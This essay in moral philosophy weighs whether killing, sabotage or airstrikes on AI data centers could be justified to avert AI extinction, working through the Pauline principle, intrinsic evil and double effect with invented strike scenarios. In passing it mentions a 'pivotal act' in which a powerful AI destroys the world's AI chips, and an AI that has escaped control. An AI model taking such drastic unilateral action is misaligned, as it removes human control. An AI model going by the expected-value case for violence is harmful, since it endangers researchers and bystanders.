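# Absolute Moral Prohibitions, Double Effect and Drastic Measures Against AI Catastrophe

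## The rule against doing evil for a good end, and the measures at issue

The Pauline principle is the rule that one may not do evil so that good may come. It is named after the apostle Paul, who touches on it in Romans 3, and it is a central rule of Catholic moral theology. Many philosophers with no religious commitment hold something like it. The rule has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who think that advanced AI may kill everyone have proposed or defended drastic ways of stopping it, including airstrikes on the data centers where companies train AI systems. They justify these actions by the size of the disaster that such measures might prevent.

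That defence can be put as simple arithmetic. About 8 billion people are alive. Suppose that some act would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%, but would require killing 1,000 people. One percent of 8 billion is 80 million, so the act "saves" 80 million lives in expectation, and killing 1,000 people to achieve this looks worthwhile. Even if the act lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a million, it would still save 8,000 lives in expectation, eight times the number it kills.

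Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5, although no holder ever receives $5. If *N* people are alive and the act would kill *K* people but lower the probability of extinction by *d*, then on this reckoning the act is worth doing whenever *d* × *N* is greater than *K*. With 8 billion alive and 1,000 killed, *d* has to exceed only one in eight million. The formula does not include the overall probability of extinction, so a person who puts it at 5% and a person who puts it at 95% get the same answer if they agree on *d*. Counting people not yet born would favor the act even more.

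Nothing is wrong with multiplying a probability by the number of lives at stake, and people do it for harmless purposes. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why a fellow mathematician had left research for AI safety, and remarks that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. A mathematician can change fields without killing anyone. The calculation becomes contentious when it is used to justify a killing, because defenders of the Pauline principle hold that, for some acts, the expected number of lives saved has no bearing on whether one may do them.

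### Paul's reply to a slander

The verse behind the principle is close to an aside in Paul's letter to Christians in Rome, where he is answering a string of objections about the standing of Jews before God. In USCCB's *Romans*, the translation published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, he argues roughly that the unfaithfulness of some in Israel cannot cancel God's faithfulness, and that human falsehood only makes God's truth stand out. An objector could then ask why God punishes people for wickedness that shows off his righteousness, and why someone whose lie adds to God's glory is still a sinner. Paul takes the objection to its conclusion by asking why we should not do evil, so that good may come. He complains that some people accuse him of teaching this, and writes, "Their penalty is what they deserve."

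The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in a lecture on the letter reproduced in SermonIndex's *Romans 3*, explained that the accusation arose because the apostles preached that where sin increased, grace abounded all the more, and hostile hearers twisted this into an invitation to sin. So the "good" in the verse is the honour of God, as the *Translation commentary on Romans 3:8* explains, and not the rescue of anyone. Paul gives no argument in reply, and the Victorian commentator in OpenBible's *Romans 3:8* observes that he "does not care to answer this argument in detail".

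It is not even clear whom the last line condemns. Aquinas says it may be people who do evil that good may come, or people who falsely accuse Paul of teaching this. On the second reading, the verse contains no direct ruling, and the principle follows only because Paul treats the contrary teaching as slander. That is weak support for what theologians later drew from it. Word on Fire's *Why We Can't Do Evil Even If Good May Come* (2020), an article from a Catholic media ministry, fairly describes the passage as both "almost tossed-off" and a cornerstone of moral theology.

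Christians treated the line as a general rule by the third century, when Cyprian quoted it in *Three Books of Testimonies Against the Jews* under the heading that a catechumen, a convert preparing for baptism, ought to stop sinning. Aquinas later supplied the reason that Paul omits, which is that one may not reach a good end through evil means, just as one may not properly deduce truth from falsity. A crime that achieves what the criminal hoped is still wrong, just as an argument from a false premise is still unsound when its conclusion happens to be true.

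### Augustine on lying to catch liars

Augustine, the North African bishop, applied the verse to a hard case in *To Consentius, Against Lying* (420). The Priscillianists, a Christian sect, thought it right to hide their beliefs by lying and even committing perjury, and some Catholics proposed to pose as members to expose them. Augustine replied that lying to bring liars to the truth is doing evil that good may come, and compared it to robbing in order to stop robbery.

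He believed that anyone who accepted the sect's teaching would lose their salvation, so the infiltrators could argue that they were saving souls, which Christians of his time considered more important than saving lives.

Some of his arguments concern results. The infiltrator who praises heretical doctrine is certain to commit blasphemy but may not achieve the rescue he hopes for, because the heretic may prove stubborn or something may interrupt the plan. The deception would also destroy trust, since a convert who learns that Catholics lie for a good cause has no reason to believe what Catholics tell him next. These are good points, but someone who weighs consequences carefully can account for them, because an expected value already includes the chance of failure and lost trust can be counted among the harms.

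Other arguments in the letter do not depend on outcomes. Augustine supposes that there is no other way to find the heretics, and concludes that it would be better to leave them hidden. He then supposes that a Priscillianist woman will certainly betray the sect's hiding places if a Catholic man sleeps with her. He assumes Consentius would not allow this, and asks why he should allow blasphemy for the same end. If a good cause can justify a lie, Augustine argues, it can also justify stealing from the rich to feed the poor, or forging a will so that a legacy goes to ransoming captives. He concludes that once people ask only why an act was done, and not what was done, they can commit any crime with honour.

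Augustine comes closest to discussing a trade of lives when he writes about Lot, who in Genesis offers his daughters to a mob to protect his guests. If one may commit a lesser sin to stop others committing a greater, Augustine argues, then one may also sin "fewer for more". An enemy could then make a good man obey just by announcing, "Unless you be wicked, I will be more wicked." Killing 1,000 people to spare 80 million is a clear case of "fewer for more". But the argument applies only partly to AI. An enemy can exploit a man who is known to accept such trades, whereas a malfunctioning machine is not bargaining with anyone. Someone who weighs lives against each other could refuse blackmail as a policy and still accept the trade when there is no blackmailer. What remains of the argument is Augustine's underlying conviction that each person answers for his own wrongdoing before he answers for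 what others do.

He still thinks Lot should do whatever he can to prevent the crime, short of committing one himself, and he advises Consentius to write refutations. He also grants that a thief who steals out of pity is less wicked than one who steals out of greed, but he holds that both have sinned.

A later defence of the principle, discussed by Flannagan (2022) in *Is Theism Incompatible with the Pauline Principle?*, appeals to the general good. In a 1712 discourse, the Irish philosopher and bishop George Berkeley argued that God frames the moral law for the well-being of all people in all ages, and that a human being must therefore keep it even where breaking it would do more good: "our Practice must be always shaped immediately by the Rule". The case for this is that people are selfish and fallible, and would judge badly when breaking the rule does more good. The argument is serious,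 but Flannagan notes that William Paley, who shared most of Berkeley's theory, allowed that a rule with an exception written into it may work better than one without. Preventing human extinction looks like a strong candidate for the exception.

### Object, end and circumstances

Someone who favors killing 1,000 people to save 80 million can accept Romans 3:8 and still argue that the killing is not evil, so the rule does not apply. Answering this objection requires a way to judge an act without first weighing the lives lost against the lives saved. Aquinas gives one in question 18 of the part of his *Summa Theologiae* on human action, available in English as New Advent's *The good and evil of human acts, in general*.

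For Aquinas, an act gets its kind from its object, which is what the person chooses to do. Using one's own property is good in kind, and taking another's is bad in kind. Circumstances, such as when, where and how much, belong to the act without determining its kind. The end is the further purpose for which the person acts. An act is good only if its object, circumstances and end are all good, and Aquinas quotes an old maxim that evil results from any single defect but good only from the complete cause. Giving alms out of vanity is therefore bad because of its end, and stealing to give alms is bad because of its object, despite the generous end.

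Aquinas thinks the end matters, and cites Aristotle's remark that a man who steals in order to commit adultery is more adulterer than thief. But such a man is also a thief. In a passage quoted in *Morality of Human Acts*, a short guide from the Catholic organisation Opus Dei, Aquinas considers robbery to help the poor. He judges that the intention is good but the will is still not upright, and cites Romans 3:8 in support.

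Much then depends on how one describes the object. The guide warns against confusing it with a physical event, since the same cut with a scalpel may be surgery or homicide. One has to ask what the person is choosing to do. Theologians dispute whether one can determine this before weighing the act's good and bad effects. The Catholic Church has ruled that one can for some acts, which it calls intrinsically evil.

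The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* gives the official summary of this teaching in paragraphs 1753 to 1756. It says that the end does not justify the means, so nobody may condemn an innocent person to save the nation. Consequences are among the circumstances of an act. Circumstances can make an act better or worse, and can lessen a person's guilt, as when someone acts from fear of death, but they cannot make right an act that is evil in itself. The *Catechism* lists murder among the acts that are always gravely wrong because of their object, and the passage ends with the rule "One may not do evil so that good may result from it."

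In these terms, the object of the bargain is killing these 1,000 people, the end is preventing extinction, and the 80 million expected lives and the probability behind them are circumstances. The calculation includes only the end and the circumstances, so if the killing is murder, no change to the figures can make it permissible. However, the stakes in the Catechism's example go no higher than a nation, and some philosophers who accept moral prohibitions think they no longer hold when the harm of keeping them is great enough.

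### How likely people think the catastrophe is

People who want to calculate whether a drastic measure would do more good than harm need a catastrophe estimate, which is a person's or group's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Public estimates are nicknamed p(doom).

The estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Yann LeCun, another of the field's founders, gives no figure but thinks the event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and 46% for the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Warnings became more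 urgent in the autumn of 2026, when Christiano said publicly that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%.

Surveys of the wider field produce lower estimates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, three of the four versions of the question had a median of 5% and the other had a median of 10%. Estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)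 compares these figures with those of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event, whose mean estimate before the discussion began was 50.5%.

Such numbers should not go straight into the formula, because many come without a date and they refer to different events. Amodei's figure, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concerns something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which most of the world's 8 billion people might survive. Hinton says that anyone who gives a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people who find the question vexing just make up a number.

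More important, the formula requires the reduction in risk that a particular act would bring about, which none of these figures measures. A catastrophe estimate gives only an upper limit, since no act can remove more risk than there is. Defenders of the bargain can reply that their threshold is so low that rough guesses will do. On the median researcher's estimate of 5%, a strike with a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting the catastrophe would reduce the risk by 0.005 percentage points, which is worth 400,000 expected lives. But the calculation must also include small chances of harm. If the same strike had even a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, that would subtract 8,000 expected lives.

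### The measures

Many people who fear extinction from AI do not want drastic measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty, on the ground that halting the race requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Signing a treaty is not an evil kind of act, so the Pauline principle does not forbid it. People consider drastic measures when agreement fails or when they expect it to fail.

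Few moral theologians have written about these measures. Stefan Riedener's paper on existential risk from a Thomist standpoint (one in the tradition of Aquinas) comes closest. Judging the measures by the older texts therefore means applying those texts to cases their authors never considered. The tradition does not class all killing as murder. It allows some force in defence of the innocent and, under the principle of double effect, some deaths that a person foresees but does not intend.

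A strike on a data center is the clearest case. A state bombs or sabotages a site where someone is training an AI system that the attackers think could cause extinction, and the people who work there may die.

Preventive war is the use of force on a larger scale against a country whose AI programme may become dangerous later, before any attack is under way or about to begin.

Private violence is violence by individuals or groups who hold no public office. They might attack researchers, executives or buildings because they believe governments will not act in time.

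Threats come before any of these measures. A government announces that it will strike if a rival keeps building, and if the rival gives in, nobody dies. But a government that makes the threat sincerely has a settled intention to carry it out.

A pivotal act is a single action that would stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI, such as destroying the world's stock of advanced AI chips. People usually imagine using a powerful AI to carry it out.

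Unlike the other measures, building the dangerous system first involves no attack. A developer who believes that a system might kill everyone builds it anyway, reasoning that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. He exposes all 8 billion people to a risk, arguing that the risk would be greater if he left the system to a rival.

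## Acts that no result can justify

The rule against condemning an innocent person to save a nation needs an argument, because the nation is full of innocent people too. Aquinas offers one in question 64 of the part of his *Summa* on justice, available in English as *Homicide*.

Aquinas argues that, considered simply as a human being, no one may be killed, not even a sinner, because killing destroys a nature that God made. But considered as a member of a community, a dangerous wrongdoer corrupts the common good, so rulers may put him to death, much as a surgeon cuts off a diseased limb. This exception cannot cover the innocent, because the lives of just people preserve the common good. He concludes that "it is in no way permitted to kill the innocent."

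The surgical comparison seems to allow a community to sacrifice a few innocent members when its whole existence is at stake, because a surgeon will also remove a healthy limb to free someone trapped under rubble. The remark about the common good does not solve this problem, since 80 million just people presumably promote the common good more than 1,000 do. Aquinas's argument is stronger if it rests on its first half. Killing a human being is then wrong unless something that person has done removes the objection, and other people's need does not count as something the person has done.

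Later in the same question, Aquinas applies Paul's rule to suicide. He says nobody may kill himself for fear of sinning later, because one may not do evil to avoid other evils, "especially lesser and less certain evils". Extinction is not a lesser evil than 1,000 deaths, but it is less certain than the deaths of people one deliberately shoots. The word "especially" suggests that for Aquinas uncertainty makes the excuse worse, but certainty would not make it valid.

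### The proportionalist challenge

In the 1960s and 1970s, a number of Catholic theologians came to doubt that anyone could draw such a line in advance. They argued that nobody can judge an act wrong before weighing its good and bad effects, a view that became known as proportionalism. In the foreword to *Splendor of Truth*, a former seminarian recalls that the theory was "all the rage" when he was a student.

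Proportionalism drew strength from an awkward feature of the tradition's treatment of killing. Catholic moralists had long allowed killing in self-defence, in just wars and in executions. They forbade murder without exception, but "murder" means wrongful killing, so the rule gives little guidance until people know which killings are wrongful. Earlier theologians had settled that partly by considering the reasons for killing, and the proportionalists asked why moralists should not consider reasons in every case.

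Peter Knauer, a German Jesuit, argued in 1965 that causing a death or an injury is a physical evil, and becomes a moral evil only when the person lacks a commensurate reason for it. He held that a reason is not commensurate, however large the benefit, if the act undermines in the long run the value it is supposed to serve. Josef Fuchs, who taught in Rome, argued in 1971 that "killing" does not name a moral kind of act until one adds the intention and the circumstances. He thought nobody can know that a rule about concrete behaviour has no exceptions, because nobody can foresee every combination of intention and circumstances.

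Proportionalists accept the Pauline principle, which forbids doing moral evil for a good end. But they regard a death, considered by itself, as only a "pre-moral" evil, a bad thing to happen. The American Jesuit Richard McCormick complained that critics kept accusing proportionalists of excusing wrong acts by good motives, when proportionalists actually claimed that the acts were not wrong.

Someone who wants to kill 1,000 people to save 80 million in expectation could use this language, but McCormick did not think it justified so much. He held that a sheriff may not hang an innocent man to calm a mob that will otherwise kill many, because the rioters are free to stop, and giving in to them damages the freedom on which everyone's life depends. For similar reasons, he thought the ban on attacking civilians in war had no exceptions in practice. His argument applies to some extent to AI, since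 the people who train dangerous systems are also free to stop, but it does not apply to a system that has already escaped control.

### John Paul II's reply

In *Veritatis Splendor*, a letter to the Catholic bishops, John Paul II (1993) rejects proportionalism by name. He grants that intentions and consequences matter. One of his objections is that nobody can add up all the good and bad effects of an act, so nobody could base an absolute duty on the total. This objection is weak against the bargain, because people who act on expected value already know that their estimates are rough. If uncertainty about the effects were the only thing wrong with killing 1,000 people, a more accurate estimate could make it right.

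His main argument, in paragraphs 78 to 83, starts from the object of the act, as Aquinas does, and does not depend on calculating consequences. He defines the object from the standpoint of the person acting. By choosing it, the person commits his will to it, so the choice itself makes him better or worse, whatever happens afterwards.

In paragraph 79 John Paul II adds that an object is good only if a person can direct it to God, the ultimate end of human life. People can work out by reason which objects qualify, from what human beings are and which goods complete them, and the commandments protect those goods. In paragraph 80 he argues that some objects by their nature cannot be directed to God, because choosing them attacks the good of a human being, whom God made in his own likeness. He calls acts with such objects intrinsically evil. He quotes an earlier pope, Paul VI, who taught that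 one may sometimes tolerate a lesser evil to avoid a greater one but may never do evil, even to protect society.

In paragraph 81, John Paul II repeats Augustine's point that a good motive does not stop such an act from being a sin. He then argues in paragraph 82 that an intention is good only if it aims at the true good of persons, so nobody can have a good intention while choosing an act that attacks that good. Prohibitions of this kind therefore bind in every case. In paragraph 83 he says that the whole dispute is about what a human being is.

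A proportionalist could accept most of this and still object to paragraph 80, asking why a choice to kill a few people out of love for everyone should contradict the good of the person. John Paul II answers that the people killed are persons too, and that the choice is against them. The warning that exceptionless norms would disappear will not trouble anyone who doubts that they exist. It also doesn't help that he illustrates intrinsically evil acts with a list from the Second Vatican Council that runs from genocide and slavery to "arbitrary imprisonment" and "subhuman living conditions". In the last two, the adjective already implies wrongdoing, which was the proportionalists' complaint about "murder".

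### Can anyone weigh lives?

John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Moral Absolutes* (1991) that the "greater good" is not a quantity people can measure before choosing, because life, knowledge and friendship have no common unit. He reasoned that if one option offered everything the others did and more, nobody would be drawn to the others and there would be nothing to decide.

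That is persuasive about a choice between a career and a friendship, but the bargain compares lives with lives, and 80 million is more than 1,000. Finnis could reply that one person's survival does not make up for another's death, because people are not portions of a single good called life. Yet a rescuer with one boat reasonably heads for the larger group, so the numbers must matter to some degree.

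The better argument is that the rescuer, unlike the killer, does not intend anyone's death. He does not want anyone in the other group dead, and his plan would go better if they swam ashore. The American theologian Germain Grisez, in Catholic Bridge's *Living a Christian Life*, argues that we must understand what it is to intend a killing before asking whether killing is ever justified. He thinks that to intend a death is to set one's will against a basic human good, and concludes that not even a state may do it. Finnis adds that absolute norms are all prohibitions, so a person can always keep all of them at once by refraining. A duty to prevent all killings could never be absolute in this way, because nobody could always fulfil it.

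### The doctrine since Francis

Pope Francis, elected in 2013, changed the emphasis without repealing the teaching. Irrazábal (2025), in *Moral Law and Pastoral Praxis*, finds a "profound tension" between the two popes. In *Amoris Laetitia* (2016), a document on marriage and the family, Francis wrote that it is not enough to ask whether someone's actions fit a general rule, and he stressed circumstances that reduce a person's guilt. In 2018 he warned against an "obsession with the law".

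*Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a Vatican declaration on human dignity, lists acts that are wrong whatever the circumstances. But it avoids the phrase "intrinsically evil acts" and reserves the word "intrinsic" for human dignity. Irrazábal interprets this as an attempt to keep exceptionless prohibitions while giving them a different foundation.

The argument continued in June 2026, when Chapp, in *Archbishop Paglia's 'Paradigm Shift' in Moral Theology Comes Into Focus*, attacked Paglia, who had led two Vatican institutes and wanted to replace "armchair theology" with attention to people's lived experience. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has made gestures toward both sides. He asked moral theologians for a "balanced synthesis" of God's laws with conscience and freedom (Catholic World Report, 2025), and in January 2026 he "categorically" rejected abortion and surrogacy (*Pope Leo issues strongest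 rebuke of abortion and surrogacy yet*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

Most of this dispute is about marriage and sex. Even Eberhard Schockenhoff, a German theologian whom Irrazábal cites for a more flexible account of natural law, keeps the category of intrinsic evil for conduct that attacks the minimum conditions of another person's existence. Deliberately killing the innocent is the least disputed example of an intrinsically evil act.

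### Anscombe on Hiroshima

In 1956 Oxford proposed to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the American president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed it. *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956) sets out the principle that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. Anscombe was a Catholic, but the principle requires no religious premise.

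She wanted every term in it taken strictly. An air force that bombs munitions factories as carefully as it can will certainly kill some innocent people. She did not call that murder, though she thought it could become murder if the attackers were unscrupulous in considering the alternatives. Hiroshima was not a borderline case, because the Allies chose to kill the people of a city to make Japan surrender.

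Truman's defenders replied that the bomb had saved more lives than it took. Anscombe agreed that, given the conditions, it probably had, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded, with enormous losses on both sides. But the Allies had helped to create those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender when they knew that Japan had twice tried to negotiate.

Anyone who presents a choice between bombing a data center and extinction should also be asked who ruled out the other options, and when. But this is a factual question, and someone who had honestly tried everything else could answer it. Anscombe's only remaining objection would then be her principle that no result can justify certain acts.

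She returned to the principle in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the essay in which she coined the word "consequentialism" for the view that results can justify anything. Teichmann (2018), in *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?*, examines the essay's central distinction between acts that are unjust only in certain circumstances and acts that are unjust in all of them. Using a man's machine without permission is normally unjust, but perhaps not if blowing it up will divert a flood. Getting a court to execute someone known to be innocent is always unjust, because no fact about the results bears on whether he deserved it. On Anscombe's account, a just person rules out such an act without weighing its results.

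This can convince a non-believer that the killing is unjust, but not that he must never do it. Anscombe knew that he could still call the act unjust but necessary. Believers in a divine lawgiver already had an answer to this, but she thought that a full answer for non-believers would need an account of virtue and human flourishing, which the philosophy of her day could not supply.

When Anscombe presented the paper, someone asked about a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She distrusted the example because people who made such a demand might well attack anyway, and nobody could know beforehand that there was no way of stalling or of staging the victim's escape. Teichmann points out that if nobody can know the possibilities beforehand, nobody can promise that there will be a way out either. He still tentatively accepts that some kinds of act are always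 unjust.

### Who counts as innocent

Much depends on the meaning of "innocent", which Aquinas and Anscombe use differently. For Aquinas, the innocent man is the opposite of the sinner. Anscombe, writing about war, uses the word to mean "not harming", and says that it has nothing to do with personal responsibility. A conscript who hates the war is not innocent in this sense, even while asleep in camp, because his role is to fight. He becomes innocent the moment he surrenders, however many people he has killed. People who supply soldiers with the means of fighting also count as harming, but a farmer whose wheat the army may eat does not.

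None of these writers had AI in mind, but the definition is easy to apply to most people in a data center. Cleaners, guards and electricians are innocent, and so are the neighbours. The engineer who runs the training is a harder case. Like a munitions worker, he makes something dangerous, but nobody is using it to attack anyone, and he would be horrified if it killed people. The claim that he is "harming" depends entirely on a forecast of what the AI will do.

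Calling him reckless or wicked does not help either, because on Anscombe's definition guilt does not make a man a legitimate target. Aquinas did allow rulers to execute grave wrongdoers, but only after a public judgment, and because, he said, a sinner falls away from human dignity. *Dignitas Infinita* teaches that nobody can lose that dignity, and in 2018 Francis had the *Catechism* changed to declare the death penalty inadmissible.

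A plan to kill AI researchers, whether to eliminate their expertise or to frighten others out of the field, therefore falls in the forbidden class, because their deaths are the means. A strike on the machines that kills people as a side effect has to be analyzed separately, under double effect.

### Lies and other people's property

Drastic measures usually involve deception. A saboteur may take a job at an AI company under a false name, or a government may deny an operation it has ordered. Aquinas, like Augustine, held that every lie is a sin, and he says that one may not lie even to rescue someone from danger. He did allow people to withhold the truth, and he allowed soldiers to lay ambushes. His rule against lying therefore forbids a saboteur to forge an identity but not to conceal a plan to cut a cable.

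Later writers disputed the rule. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, argued that a false statement is a lie only if it violates the hearer's right to the truth, so deceiving a murderer could be permissible. The first edition of the modern *Catechism* defined lying similarly, but the Vatican removed the qualification in 1997. Anscombe kept the strict view, but in a paper that Teichmann discusses, she wrote that someone who can see no alternative does better to lie than to betray an unjustly persecuted fugitive. In her view, the lie is still a sin, and a better person might have found a way to avoid it.

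A rule can be absolute even if some breaches of it are minor. Aquinas regarded a lie told to help someone as a minor sin. On the strict view, a saboteur who lies his way into a data center and wrecks it when it is empty has done wrong, but the wrong is far less grave than murder.

Wrecking the building itself is a different kind of act. Aquinas says in *Homicide* that a man who kills his neighbour's ox sins against the owner's property and does not commit homicide. Two questions later he says that a person may take another's goods, openly or in secret, when a need is so urgent and evident that it must be met with whatever is at hand, as when someone is in imminent danger and there is no other remedy. He holds that this is not properly theft, and that a person may also do it to help a neighbour. His reason is that God provided material things to meet human needs, and no division of property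 can override that purpose.

Anscombe's example of the exploding machine extends the permission from taking goods to destroying them. If the danger from a data center were as plain as a flood, the tradition would in principle allow someone to destroy the chips while sparing the staff. But Aquinas's strict conditions include evident need, and estimates of AI catastrophe differ so widely that it is hard to call the need evident. Anscombe also warned that a reasonable forecast of better results does not excuse every seizure of property.

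### Can a new description change the act?

A sceptic may suspect that classifying acts this way is only a matter of wording. If taking bread is not theft when the taker is starving, perhaps killing an engineer is not murder but "defending humanity" when the world is at stake. John Paul II might seem to invite this argument, because he defines the object of an act from the standpoint of the person who acts. Critics have also complained that the Church treats the object as a bare physical event when it discusses sex and as a knowing choice elsewhere. Crisis Magazine's *Locating Right and Wrong* rejects this charge, pointing out that John Paul II expressly denies that the object is a physical event.

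Describing an act by its purpose does not change what the act is. If a man says he is defending humanity by killing these engineers, then he has chosen to kill them, and defending humanity is his reason. A new description can matter, though, when it reports a fact that changes the act. Once an enemy soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, shooting him would mean shooting someone who has surrendered.

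The objection is harder to answer when it concerns property. Blowing up the machine is no injustice precisely because doing so will divert the flood, and Anscombe concedes that expected consequences sometimes help to determine what is just. Why should they do so for machines and never for people? Aquinas would answer that goods exist to serve human needs, so an owner's claim was always limited by the needs of others, whereas a human being does not exist for other people's use. Treating the two cases differently depends on this substantial claim about persons. Someone who thinks that a life, like a machine, may be sacrificed when enough people need it will not find a contradiction in his position merely by examining his words.

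Aquinas did not always apply this prohibition strictly. He asks what a judge should do when false witnesses have convicted a man whom the judge knows to be innocent. The judge must question the witnesses closely and, if that fails, refer the case to a superior. If neither course is possible, Aquinas says, he may pass the sentence without sin, because it is the witnesses who kill the man. Anscombe considered knowingly punishing a man for what he has not done the clearest example of injustice.

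## Double effect, worked through on a strike against a data center

A state that bombs a data center cannot blame the deaths on others, as Aquinas's judge could, because its own bombs kill the people inside. Its best defence is that it aimed at the machines and did not intend anyone to die. The principle of double effect sets the conditions that this defence must meet.

### The airstrike proposal

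The best-known call for such a strike comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, and Yudkowsky replied in TIME that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium, with no exception for governments or militaries, under which governments would shut down the large clusters of chips used to train AI, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as training methods improved, and track every chip sold.

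Yudkowsky also argued that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He wrote that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and even accept some risk of nuclear war. Critics pointed out that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

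Yudkowsky restated the proposal three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He wants states to use the force, and to announce it so clearly that everyone could avoid it, much as people avoid prison by paying their taxes. If North Korea built an unmonitored data center with stolen chips, he would have diplomats warn the country to shut the site down, or conventional weapons would destroy it. He rejects the claim that he wanted to use nuclear weapons on data centers, since an ordinary missile would be enough. He also says that the strike would protect a ban already in force everywhere else, and that destroying one site while the others kept running would achieve nothing.

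MIRI has turned the idea into treaty language in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and in the November 2025 report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In both, Article XII lets a state take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. The state may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a regime.

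Article XII also requires states to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives a commander considerable latitude. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) leaves out the qualification and describes a plain duty to minimise collateral harm. An Executive Council would later review whether each action was necessary and proportionate. In the November version, the council at first consists of the United States and China and acts by unanimous consent, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. The book's version has a council of fifteen that decides by majority.

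### From self-defence to the four conditions

Aquinas discusses killing in self-defence in article 7 of question 64, immediately after the article that forbids killing the innocent. Augustine had doubted that a private person could kill an attacker without sin. Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects, one intended and one outside the intention, and that an act gets its moral kind from what the person intends. Someone who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death lies outside that intention. But the force must be proportionate to the end, so he does wrong if he uses more than he needs. Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, treats excessive force as evidence that the defender meant to kill. That is often true, but a frightened person can use too much force without intending to kill.

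Aquinas holds that a private person may not intend to kill his attacker, but a soldier or an officer of the law may, because he has public authority and acts for the common good. A soldier therefore doesn't need double effect to justify shooting at an enemy soldier, but he does need it when his weapons will also kill people he may not target.

Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish Dominican, held that an army fighting a just war could fire cannon at a fortress even though innocent people inside would die, if it had no other way to carry on the war. He added that it would be wrong to kill many innocent people in taking a fortress that would hardly affect the outcome of the war.

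Cataldo credits the Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury with first stating the modern conditions explicitly, in 1850. An act that has both a good and a bad effect is permissible only if it meets all four:

1. The act itself, judged by its object, is good or at least not wrong in kind.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
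4. There is a proportionate reason, which means that the good is weighty enough to justify accepting the harm.

The standard medical example is a pregnant woman with cancer of the womb. A surgeon removes the womb to save her, knowing that the fetus will die. Removing a diseased organ is a legitimate act, the surgeon does not want the fetus to die, and its death does nothing to cure the cancer. If the operation is the only way to save her, saving her life is a proportionate reason to accept the fetus's death.

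Aquinas's rule about excessive force forbids a defender to use more violence than the defence requires. The modern requirement of a proportionate reason goes further, because the thing defended must also be worth the harm. If the only way to stop a thief from escaping with an umbrella is to shoot him, shooting him is the least force that will work, but saving an umbrella is not a proportionate reason for causing a death.

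### Three strikes that kill twenty people

The following cases are invented. A country is training an AI system that a coalition of other states believes could cause human extinction, and diplomacy has failed. The coalition considers three operations. Each would kill 20 people, none of them soldiers, delay the project by two years, and reduce the probability of extinction by the same amount.

*The night strike.* Missiles hit the data center at three in the morning on a Sunday, when 20 guards and technicians are at work instead of the usual 300. The chips burn and the 20 people die.

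*The targeted killings.* Agents kill 20 researchers in their homes because only they know how to finish the system. The data center is untouched.

*The district bombing.* Missiles hit a residential district in the capital and kill 20 residents. The government closes the project because it is afraid of losing more citizens.

Under the expected-value formula, killing 20 people is worthwhile in all three cases whenever it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in 400 million.

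Double effect distinguishes them. The object of the night strike is to destroy machines, which Aquinas and Anscombe would not class as always wrong. The coalition does not intend the deaths. If the staff walked out an hour before the missiles arrived, it would carry on and be relieved. The deaths are also not a means to the delay, since destroying the chips stops the training whether or not anyone dies. The night strike therefore meets the first three conditions, and whether it is permissible depends on whether there is a proportionate reason.

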